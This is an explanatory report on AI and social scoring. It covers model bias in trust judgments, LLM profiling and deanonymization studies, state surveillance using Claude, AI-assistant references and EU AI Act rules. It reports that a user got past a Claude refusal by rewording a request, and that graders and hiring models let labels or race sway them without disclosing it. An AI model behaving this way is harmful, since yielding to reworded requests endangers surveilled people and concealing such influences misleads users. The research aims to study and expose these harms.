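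The researchers changed only the description of the participant, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor". They tested 22 descriptions on ten configurations (models at particular reasoning settings), with 30 sessions for each combination. Many answers were exactly 0.5 and almost none fell between 0.5 and 0.6, so the models apparently disregarded reports instead of giving them slightly less weight.

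| Model, reasoning effort | Set aside, Black / white participants | Average trust in the rest, Black / white | Gap in overall trust, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% / 13% | 0.84 / 0.81 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.02 |
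| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.05 |

If a model sets aside a share s of reports and gives the others an average trust of t, then:

overall trust = (1 − s) × t + s × 0.5

For Luna at high effort, this comes to 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants. Excluding the reports Luna set aside would make it appear to slightly favour Black participants. The bias was far from universal, as the table shows. But a safety layer in Claude Fable 5.1 blocked 66% of sessions with a Black participant before the model could answer, compared with 41% of sessions with a white participant.

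Arnold and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that discourages models from using race. Luna often wrote that it was not considering the participant's race, and then disregarded the report as well. A model that disregarded a job reference in this way could harm an applicant without giving her a low rating.

The obvious remedies backfired. When the researchers warned Luna, running at low effort, that reports are not always accurate, it set aside 72% of Black participants' reports and 37% of white participants'. When they told it to ignore the description, it set aside most reports from every group. Feedback over twelve rounds worked better. The researchers scored the stated reliability and revealed whether each report had been true, and by the last rounds the racial gap was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations they tested. A tenant-screening company could not fully reproduce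 this feedback, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have paid their rent.

### Judging people by their dialect

The way a person writes is harder to remove from a file than their race, and it can affect how language models rate them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed models text in African American English and in Standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They also judged hypothetical trials for an unspecified crime, in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. They convicted speakers of African American English about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for speakers of Standard American English. Yet the models described African Americans fairly favourably when the question named the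 group. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Later models still show the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model rated 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning on traits such as intelligence and laziness. The tweets in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap widened when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking applicants. Naming the dialect widened it further, contrary to the 2024 result. Extra training to score both versions equally reduced the bias on some traits but worked less consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

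*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models that anyone can download, using 260 sentences in four varieties of English. It measured how likely each model was to follow a sentence with favourable or unfavourable words about its writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than Standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than Standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

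One possible source of the bias is the reward models that developers use in training to score a language model's answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models often score standard English higher than African American English, and match human preferences less well when scoring the latter. None of these dialect studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the bias has shrunk.

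### From test answers to decisions

A biased association in a test doesn't always lead to a biased decision. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but does not systematically favour men when it selects candidates for those jobs.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models put more effort into work that serves outcomes they say they prefer. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country, if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of cases, about the same as chance. They preferred the work of models urged to try hard in 76.8% of cases, so they could detect extra effort.

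This is good evidence against the idea that models pursue the rankings as goals in everything they do. It is weaker evidence about scoring, because a model can favour some tenants without a motive, simply by having to give an answer, much as it does in the forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found stable preferences in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose, but the choices were between kinds of work, not people.

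*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on grading. In its experiments, coding agents marked texts that all came from the same language model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to texts labelled with the name of a more capable model, and mostly did not tell the user that the names had influenced them. An instruction to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which models favoured female and Black candidates in realistic hiring tests without mentioning it in their reasoning. The preference for Black candidates is the opposite of the dialect bias, so an employer can't assume that a model will be biased in the same direction when an application states someone's race as when their writing suggests it.

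These experiments show that a model's valuations can affect advice, grades and hiring choices, but not how much they affect the scores companies now use.

### Developers' rules on rating people

The clearest published rules on rating people apply to AI companies' customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including through social scoring. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. A letting agency that secretly asked Claude how reliable an applicant is as a person would probably break Anthropic's rule, but it might not if it disclosed the rating in its application form.

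The guidance for the models themselves is broader. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to apply consistent standards to similar cases and not to give out private information about people. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude includes fairness and privacy among many values that Claude should weigh. Such general principles leave a lot to the model's judgment when a user pastes in a neighbour's posts and asks it to rate the neighbour's honesty out of ten. The model usually can't check whether the neighbour has agreed to this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies don't bind a company that downloads another developer's model and runs it on its own computers.

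## How more capable AI could extend the scoring of people

People's digital footprints have long held more than anyone had time to read. An investigator needed hours to go through years of one person's posts, and many of those posts were under pseudonyms that an employer or official could not trace. Language models can read the posts quickly and can often link the pseudonymous ones to the person who wrote them.

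More capable AI could extend the scoring of people in two ways. A company or government can compile a file on someone from what they have left online, without asking them. Or people can volunteer a reference from an AI assistant that has access to their emails, work and habits. Much of the first already works, at least in tests and against chosen targets. The second is mostly a forecast, though narrow versions exist.

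### A file on anyone who posts

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a program that used GPT-4 to read the posts and comments of 250 Reddit users, about 860 per person. On average it produced 86 facts about each user, including jobs, health conditions and relationships. Some came from remarks that look harmless, such as one man's worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, which hinted at his height. AutoProfiler worked more than 120 times faster than human profilers, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

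Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the facts. AutoProfiler rated about 98% of its facts high-confidence, and the researchers agreed with all of those they checked. But the users were pseudonymous, so this agreement mainly shows that the program drew the same conclusions from the posts as a careful reader would. If someone on Reddit pretends to be a surgeon, the program may list that as a fact and the researchers may agree.

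Ines Moreau's letting agency cannot use a file on "bluefinch82" unless somebody can connect the account to her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models can make such connections. They mostly used accounts whose owners they already knew, such as those of Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. (Hacker News is a forum for programmers.) The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers before giving the accounts to the models.

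| Task | People correctly matched | Share of the models' answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Name 338 Hacker News users by searching the web | 67% | 90% |
| Find LinkedIn members' accounts among 89,000 on Hacker News | 45% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones, among 10,000 profiles | About a third | 99% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums, among 9,781 profiles | 3% | 99% |

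The web searches cost $1 to $4 per person. On the second task, an older method that did not use language models found 0.1% of the accounts. In a further test, the search agent tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. It gave names for 11, and the researchers judged nine to be correct, though they could not fully verify this.

More capable AI could also identify people from old, anonymized data. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search histories without their names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 of these histories, chosen because they kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Any searches those ten had made about illness or debt could then be linked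 to them by name.

Ko and colleagues also found that agents may identify people without being asked. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases when given an ordinary analysis task and two sources to compare, one of them anonymised. Agents told to protect privacy identified people less often, but they also did the task less well. A screening company that asks an agent for an overview of an applicant could therefore receive material from an account she never mentioned.

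The methods in these studies weaken three old limits on scoring whole populations. The first is cost. In the Chinese systems described earlier, people had to read the reports and visit the homes. At $1 to $4 per person, searching the web for information on all of Rongcheng's 740,000 adults would cost between about $0.7 million and $3 million. The second is format, because traditional scoring needs data in tidy columns, but most of what people write is prose. The third is that people keep parts of their lives apart. Someone can discuss debts on one forum and an illness on another, and use her own name only for work. A program that links the accounts combines what she told three different audiences. Lermen and colleagues note that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change is that an investigation now costs less.

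### False matches and missing facts

Most people are harder to identify than these tests suggest, since someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a forum profile probably wasn't trying to hide. People who write more are also easier to identify. On the film forums, when 90% of the models' answers were right, the models matched 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A score built this way would rest on a lot of evidence about people who write often and very little about everyone else.

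False matches are a bigger problem than the table suggests. In most of the tests, everyone the models looked for had an account to find. In ordinary use many people have none, and any account a model picks for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues use this formula:

share of matches that are right = a × t / (a × t + a × w + (1 − a) × f)

The share of matches that are right depends on how many of the people searched for have an account in the pool. Suppose that when a person has an account, the system finds it 50% of the time and picks a wrong one 2% of the time, and that when a person has none, it picks one anyway 1% of the time. If everyone has an account, 96% of the matches are right. If one person in ten has one, 82% are right, and if one in a hundred has one, only 33% are.

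A searcher can reduce false matches by accepting only the matches a model is most confident in. Lermen and colleagues calculate that models could then still find about 9% of the people who have an account, with 90% of matches correct, even if only one search in 10,000 had an account to find. But that requires a false match rate of no more than about one in a million, and they estimated the rate from 5,000 searches. A program that makes no false matches in 5,000 searches could still have a true rate of six in 10,000, in which case only about 1.5% of its matches would be correct.

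A false match would put a stranger's posts in Ines's file, and she could dispute them only if she learned that the file exists. Even then, proving that she did not write something under another name would be much harder than rebutting another tenant's eviction record, which she could do by showing where she lived at the time.

Character is harder to check than a fact such as whether someone works as a nurse, because there is still no agreed record of whether a person is honest. When language models rated Italians from their Facebook posts, the ratings agreed only weakly with questionnaires. Low cost makes this problem more dangerous, since a company can now afford to score every applicant's character without knowing whether the scores work.

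### State-linked profiling with commercial models

Governments that want to monitor their critics may use scoring systems before they are shown to be accurate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes state-linked users who used Claude for surveillance. The company banned their accounts.

One group of accounts, which Anthropic links to the Chinese government, compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Christians. Its templates had fields for scandals and leverage. The unit had once employed many teams of analysts, but was now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Another operation, probably a contractor's, used Claude to score news and social media content by political sensitivity for official briefings. In Iran, a security unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition accounts.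 Its case files recorded people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts, and included a tab labelled "action".

Claude's refusals gave only partial protection. In one Chinese case, Claude declined to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.

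The case closest to covering a whole population is in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a file on any phone number without a court order. It runs on other models on local computers, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it.

This is Anthropic's account of its own customers. The company picked the most notable cases, and it is only moderately confident or less about who was behind some of them. It also can't see how people use other developers' models. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) mentions one such case, in which OpenAI found that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

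Most of these operations went after groups that the same governments had long targeted. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing its targets, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). He added that some users moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. None of the cases involves a general score for every citizen. But one office did work that once needed many teams, which suggests that a lack of staff will protect people less than it has in the past.

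### An assistant that vouches for its user

AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026), a guest essay from June, argues that people may bring a similar degree of scrutiny on themselves. It concerns attestations, which are statements about a person by a system that holds their data and that others can rely on. A character reference from an AI assistant would be one. The argument runs as follows:

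1. People will give AI assistants wide access to their lives, because an assistant with more access is more useful.
2. An assistant with enough access could say whether its user is reliable at work, honest with money or committed as a partner, and others would believe it.
3. Asking for such a reference would cost the user almost nothing.
4. People with good references will share them to get better treatment.
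5. Those who share nothing will then look worse, so the next-best people will share too, until silence itself is a warning sign.
6. Privacy laws can restrict what others take from people, but not what people choose to give.

The first premise has the most support. Some users already connect AI agents to their medical records and bank accounts, and wearable devices can record a whole day. The essay also gives examples of people trading data for benefits, including discounts for drivers and Zhima Credit, whose high scorers got easier access to a dating site. The legal scholar Scott Peppet gave a similar warning in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), before language models could read the records.

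The fifth premise describes what economists call unraveling. The essay credits it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

### Five applicants

Suppose an employer is considering five applicants, whose usefulness to it would be 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each applicant can prove their own figure or stay silent, and the employer values every silent applicant at the average of the silent group.

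If nobody discloses, the employer values all five applicants at the average, 60. The applicants worth 80 and 100 gain by disclosing, which lowers the average of those who haven't disclosed to 40. The applicant worth 60 now gains by disclosing too, and the average falls to 30. Then the applicant worth 40 discloses, and the employer can work out that the last one is worth 20.

The process stops earlier if disclosure carries a burden, such as time, a fee or the discomfort of being known. If the burden is 15, the applicant worth 40 would keep only 25 after disclosing, less than the 30 from staying silent, so the lowest two stay silent. If it is 25, the lowest three stay silent. The table shows what each applicant has left after subtracting the burden.

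| Worth to the employer | Nobody discloses | Disclosure is free | Disclosure costs 15 | Disclosure costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 85 | 75 |
| 80 | 60 | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 40 (silent) |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 30 (silent) | 40 (silent) |
| 20 | 60 | 20 (silent) | 30 (silent) | 40 (silent) |

If disclosing costs 25, the applicant worth 80 chooses to disclose and ends up with 55, less than the 60 they had when nobody disclosed. They disclose because staying silent would now leave them with 50 or less. "Voluntary" is therefore a poor description of disclosure once the first few people have shared their references.

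The outcome also depends on where the process starts. If everyone begins by disclosing, the employer values a silent applicant at 20. With a disclosure cost of 15, the applicant worth 40 keeps disclosing, because that leaves them with 25 rather than 20. The same cost would have kept them silent if no one had been disclosing at the start. A cost high enough to stop AI references from spreading may therefore be too low to reverse the practice later.

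### What employers and investors ask for now

The clearest example so far is Paxel, a free tool from Y Combinator, an American company that invests in start-ups. Paxel analyses records of people's sessions with AI coding assistants, and by late 2026 it had covered about 4.9 million sessions. It profiles each user on steering, execution, engineering, product instinct and planning. Applicants to Startup School Taipei, one of Y Combinator's events, can attach their profile to show reviewers their scores.

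Y Combinator calls Paxel an experiment and concedes that nobody yet knows what building well with coding agents means, so it is scoring people on something it has not defined. Its examples of what users have learned include how often they work late at night and how often they thank the AI. Descriptions of habits like these could easily become judgments of character.

*Closing the Loop*, by an applicant, vmysla, describes an experimental question on Y Combinator's main application form that asked applicants for their most impressive session with a coding agent. This resembles a portfolio more than a reference because applicants choose which session to submit.

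LinkedIn uses a narrower kind of attestation. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the makers of several AI tools would certify users' skill based on how they use the software, and that users could choose to show the certificates on their profiles. LinkedIn later extended this to other technical skills, according to Social Media Today. Descript, one of the partners, shares only a certificate's name and level, such as "Video Editing - Expert", and not the user's projects or usage data, so an employer learns about one relevant skill but nothing about the rest of the applicant's life.

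The evidence that employers ask for chat histories is much weaker. Blogchatter's *Your ChatGPT history is not your resume* (2026) relays a founder's claim that he hired a candidate he had been unsure about after asking for their ChatGPT history and liking it. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Your ChatGPT history as a hiring test?* (2026) discusses a Reddit user's claim that an interviewer told them to have ChatGPT analyse their behavioural tendencies. Both claims come from unverified social media posts.

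Employers can already search what staff type into AI tools at work. Microsoft's compliance software, for instance, logs every exchange with its assistant Copilot. But no employer has been shown to have disciplined someone for the contents of such chats, according to *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026).

| Practice | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models infer facts from posts and link accounts | Observed in research tests |
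| State-linked users profile chosen targets with AI | Observed, according to Anthropic |
| Software makers certify a skill from usage | Observed on LinkedIn |
| An investor sees scores based on AI sessions | Observed at Y Combinator |
| Employers ask for chat histories | Claimed online, unverified |
| Assistants give general character references | Forecast |
| Refusing to share an AI reference looks suspicious | Forecast |
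| One score for everyone, drawn from all they post | Forecast |

### What could stop the unraveling

AI assistants could move from certifying a user's video editing to certifying their honesty only if people would believe the references. The company behind an assistant earns money from the user, who might leave if it gave bad references. Landlords would therefore have reason to distrust its praise, as they do when an applicant's friend poses as a former landlord. An independent certifier would not have that conflict of interest, but it would need access to the same private data. Whoever produces the references, how the model values different groups of people may also affect them.

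If employers do believe the references, inaccuracy won't stop the unraveling. Employers will sort people by their ratings instead of their real worth. A conscientious worker whose assistant rates her poorly would have to choose between sharing a bad reference and sharing none, and employers already distrust people who share none.

People can also game an assistant by using it only when they are behaving well. The essay argues that this is hard to keep up as assistants become more useful, and that employers will put more trust in references based on fuller records. Fuller records would make cheating harder but also more rewarding, and people could use another AI model to help write months of plausible conversations. Paxel runs on applicants' own computers, so they choose which projects it analyses. A fuller record also includes messages from friends and colleagues, who never agreed to have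 them used to assess someone else.

Refusing to disclose can protect other people if employers can't tell why someone is silent. Suppose disclosure is free, but the applicant worth 100 refuses on principle. The applicants worth 80 and 60 still disclose, which leaves 100, 40 and 20 in the silent group, with an average of 53. The applicant worth 40 does better by staying silent, so disclosure spreads no further. But the person who refused loses 47, and the benefit goes to the applicants worth 40 and 20. Few people will make that sacrifice alone, so a norm of refusal would probably need a union or professional body behind it. Silence protects people less if an employer can buy a file on them for a few dollars.

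People may be less suspicious of withheld information than the theory assumes. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that participants who received no information did not assume the worst often enough, so people with poor results could gain by withholding them. An employer using software to compare thousands of applicants might correct that mistake.

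Law can restrict the people who ask for a reference or act on it, so it can do more than the essay's last premise allows. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to ask disability-related questions before making a conditional job offer. Ohio Employer Law Blog argues that asking for a summary of someone's chatbot conversations could break this rule, since many people discuss depression, medication or addiction in them. In the EU, consent must be freely given, and regulators generally doubt that workers can freely refuse an employer.

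If a law only bans employers from asking for information, eager applicants can still volunteer it, which starts the unraveling that pressures everyone else to disclose. Banning employers from using the information removes the reason to volunteer it. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits employers from requesting an applicant's genetic data or basing a hiring decision on it. California similarly bans insurers from using driving data to set rates, so careful drivers gain no discount by sharing their data, and insurers can't charge others more for keeping theirs private. A ban on use is easier to enforce against insurers, which have to file their rates with the state, than against employers, who can read a glowing reference and give some other reason for the hire.

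## Which laws ban social scoring, and what the bans leave out

The European Union has the best-known law against social scoring. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act has forbidden companies and public bodies to sell or use an AI system for scoring people if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time.
2. It relies on their social behaviour, or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
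3. The score leads to worse treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or out of proportion to the behaviour, or without justification.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain in detail how to apply these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

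### The conditions one by one

The ban covers only AI systems, and the Act's definition leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. One of the Commission's examples of a forbidden practice is an AI system that uses family status and level of education to look for fraud in student housing grants. The Dutch agency that did something similar used fixed rules, so the ban would probably not have stopped it. The ban would probably not cover Rongcheng's table of points either. In a report on its consultation, the European Commission (2025) recorded the opposite worry, that the definition might accidentally include traditional software.

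The condition about time applies to the period the data covers. A system that uses cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp to judge over time who might abscond meets it, but a single rating from one specific setting does not. A language model that reads ten years of Ines Moreau's posts in a minute would also meet it. A rating of one short video interview probably would not.

Almost anything about a person can count as social behaviour or a personal characteristic. The European Commission lists volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules as behaviour, and income, address, health, reliability and type of car as characteristics. The ban does not cover company scores unless they combine ratings of individuals, such as a firm's employees, and directly affect those people. Most of China's official ratings concern companies, so the ban would not cover them.

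Worse treatment can fall under the ban even if it causes no harm. The Commission counts singling someone out for an extra inspection as "unfavourable treatment", which weakens the Swedish benefit agency's argument that a wrongly selected parent suffers no disadvantage. The score must play an important enough part in the treatment, but it need not be the only cause, and it can come from another organisation. Rewards can count too, since favouring some people means treating others less well, so a city that only gives perks for good scores is not automatically exempt. But an online shop may give faster refunds to customers who rarely return things, because everyone else can still use the normal process.

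A large share of AI scoring meets these conditions, so most disputes will be about whether the context is unrelated or the treatment disproportionate. As one example of disproportionate treatment, the Commission describes a city that withdraws benefits from residents whom an AI system rates as less trustworthy, partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. The ban is not meant to affect lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, such as credit scoring based on income and debts. If a regulator investigates, the organisations that supply and use the system must show that the data is relevant and the treatment proportionate.

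### Five cases

| Case | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office scores people by their social media | Banned | No apparent link between social habits and tax |
| Life insurer sets prices by bank spending | Banned if the spending is unrelated to the insurance | Where the data came from |
| Car insurer charges more for risky driving | Allowed | Whether the increase matches the risk |
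| Passengers rate their drivers | Allowed | Adding up people's ratings is not AI scoring |
| Applicant offers a reference from an AI assistant | Unclear | What the reference covers, and who loses by it |

In an example from the European Commission, a tax authority runs an AI tool over everyone's tax returns. The tool may use data on income and property, but not unrelated data such as people's social habits or internet connections. Social media posts that bear directly on tax are a harder case. If a man declares €15,000 a year and posts pictures of his new yacht, the tax office has a reason to check his return. An inspector who follows up that contradiction is checking a fact, but a tool that scores every taxpayer's lifestyle puts the whole population under observation to find a few such cases.

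In the Commission's insurance example, a company gets customers' spending records from a bank and uses AI to refuse them life insurance or raise their premiums. The Commission assumes that the spending has nothing to do with eligibility, and so avoids the harder case of spending that does predict risk. Someone who buys cigarettes every day is more likely to die early, but the customer made those purchases in a shop, and the bank recorded them to run an account. If statistical relevance is enough to relate two contexts, an insurer can justify using nearly any data that improves its forecasts. Otherwise, it must ask about smoking on the application form, where the customer knows why it wants the answer.

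A car insurer may raise the premium of a driver whose tracking device shows speeding, if the increase is proportionate. The Commission gives no formula for this. If a driver's habits raise the claims an insurer expects from €400 to €480 a year, the insurer could easily defend adding about €80 to the premium, but not doubling it. The speeding example assumes that the insurer openly offers a tariff based on driving data. General Motors' secret sales of driving data would fit it less well, and in Europe they would also have broken data protection law.

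Star ratings for drivers and hosts are outside the ban because they only add up individual people's opinions. This changes if a platform combines the ratings with other information and has an AI system judge the person. Platforms may also profile users for safety with relevant data. Airbnb's patented method, which looks for narcissism and "badness" in people's blog posts, would be much harder to defend as safety profiling.

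The Commission does not discuss references from AI assistants, but its guidelines cover data that people provide themselves. Genicot points out in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that the ban has no exception for consent, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so an applicant's consent would not make a banned reference lawful. If she applies for a programming job, a reference on her coding drawn from her coding sessions would probably be allowed, while one on her honesty drawn from her private messages is more likely to fall under the ban because it uses data from an unrelated part of her life.

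The applicant who refuses to provide a reference has less protection. The Commission reads the ban as requiring that the score lead to worse treatment of the person it evaluates, and nobody has evaluated him. He could cite the Commission's view that favouring some people disadvantages others, but the Commission's examples are public programmes for jobs, housing and resettlement. The ban may therefore miss the main victims of unraveling, who lose out because they stayed silent.

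### Fines, regulators and a delay

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. Small firms face the lower of the two amounts, so a screening company with a turnover of €3 million would risk €210,000. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a welfare agency in some countries may have to stop using a system without being fined for having used it.

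National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban under rules that have applied since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum found in the first half of 2026 that no regulator had announced any action over social scoring. The ban may still have had some effect, since Sweden's benefit agency said it had stopped using its model to check whether it complied with the AI Act.

On 31 July 2026, the campaign groups Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom asked the new head of the Dutch data protection authority for more enforcement in a welcome letter, *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026). They complained that the government regularly uses experimental profiling algorithms on citizens, and that proposals to deregulate in Europe are putting privacy under pressure.

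Many scores that the ban does not cover fall into the AI Act's "high-risk" class, which includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets benefits. The suppliers and users of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and arrange human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment kept the ban on social scoring and added one on apps that create fake nude images.

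During the 16-month delay, a hiring score that is flawed but not bad enough to count as illegal social scoring does not have to meet the AI Act's standards for data or oversight, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. Lenders face stricter limits because the EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids them to take information from social networks when they assess a borrower.

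### A ban on an imagined China?

Critics have good reason to think the EU wrote its ban with China in mind. In 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, justified the ban by saying that China uses social scoring to control individuals. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, covered only public authorities and referred to people's "trustworthiness". In the critics' view, the EU has outlawed a national score for every citizen, which China never introduced, and has left alone the credit, insurance, hiring and fraud scores that Europeans meet in daily life.

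Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (October 2023) presented a joint proposal with two other groups to strengthen the ban before it became law. The groups pointed to benefit systems in France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Ireland that were making it harder for people to afford housing and food.

Genicot, a legal scholar in Brussels, began with the same suspicion but concluded that the ban could be a useful tool against ordinary European scoring. His argument has these steps:

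1. The definition of a social score is so broad that it fits practically any score an AI system gives a person.
2. What makes a score illegal is therefore how somebody uses it, whatever its designers intended.
3. The final law covers companies as well as governments.
4. A credit score is lawful when a bank uses it for a loan, but can become a banned social score when an employer uses it to choose staff.
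5. Even a score with one narrow purpose is illegal if the resulting treatment is unjustified or disproportionate.

The Commission's guidelines support much of this, but they are weaker confirmation than an independent source would be, because Genicot sent a draft of his article to the team writing them and some of his statements went directly into the text.

Step 5 is the most open to dispute. The law compares the treatment with the "gravity" of a person's behaviour, as if every score were a punishment. Suppose a bank refuses Ben a loan partly because people in his phone's contact list have defaulted. Knowing someone who defaulted is not misconduct, so any penalty for it seems disproportionate. The bank would reply that it is forecasting whether Ben will repay, not penalising him, and that his contacts are one valid signal among many. If courts accept this reply, the proportionality test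 will rarely matter for predictive scores. If they reject it, many lenders and insurers will have to drop data that predicts well because customers could not reasonably expect it to count against them.

Reading the ban narrowly could also help people with little credit history, who can benefit when lenders consider unusual data such as rent and phone payments. A lender that fears a fine of 7% of its turnover may stop collecting this data. Case-by-case judgment makes this more likely because the lender cannot know in advance whether its use of the data is legal. China's national lists of permitted records and penalties are more predictable, though they can also permit bad practices.

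The wording of the ban supports Genicot's broad reading, but he concedes that it is unclear whether courts will adopt it. Even a broad ban protects people little better than a narrow one if no regulator applies it.

### The Dutch consultation

The Dutch data protection authority opened a public consultation on how to interpret the ban on 18 December 2024, according to DataGuidance. Amnesty International Nederland responded jointly with Bits of Freedom and a Dutch committee of human rights lawyers. CAIDP Europe, a group that campaigns on AI policy, asked for an unambiguous ban without loopholes.

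The regulator published a summary of the responses in 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*, respondents cited research in which openness about a scoring system increased people's trust in the procedure but did not guarantee fair outcomes. People relied too much on the scores, and those with low scores found it hard to recover. Similarly, players in the Munich laboratory experiment punished a bad grade more harshly when the scoring was transparent. Respondents therefore also wanted independent audits and a way to challenge scores. The respondents were companies, public bodies, foundations and researchers who chose to take part, and their preferences don't show how the regulator will decide a case.

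### Amnesty's call for a wider ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) called on all states to ban risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. Amnesty defines risk profiling as assessing how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. Its ban would be much wider than the EU's ban on social scoring. It would cover systems with fixed rules as well as AI, and would apply even when a human makes the final decision and regardless of where the data came from. The EU separately bans predicting crimes, but only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits.

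Amnesty's legal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Treating people differently on grounds such as ethnicity is discrimination unless the state has a reasonable and objective justification.
2. Risk profiling treats people differently by design, and the burden falls mainly on groups that are already worse off.
3. Preventing fraud and crime is a legitimate aim, but there is little published evidence that profiling achieves it, and less harmful methods exist.
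4. The harms, which include debt, eviction and false accusations, are therefore out of proportion to the benefits.
5. Risk profiling in these fields is therefore discrimination under international human rights law.

As alternatives, Amnesty proposes simpler forms, help desks, plain-language guidance, random checks and investigations that start from concrete evidence about a particular person. For other fields, such as bank fraud detection, it asks for safeguards, including impact assessments, public registers and ways to challenge a result, instead of a ban.

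The argument depends mostly on its third step. Supporters of profiling say it makes decisions more consistent and directs scarce investigators where they are needed. The invented fraud score described earlier, in which 1% of 100,000 claimants cheat, illustrates the strongest version of their case. Using the score, the agency flags 10,700 people and finds 800 fraudsters. The other 9,900 people are honest. Finding 800 fraudsters by random checks would take about 80,000 checks and trouble 79,200 honest people. If the agency made only 10,700 random checks, it would find about 107 fraudsters.

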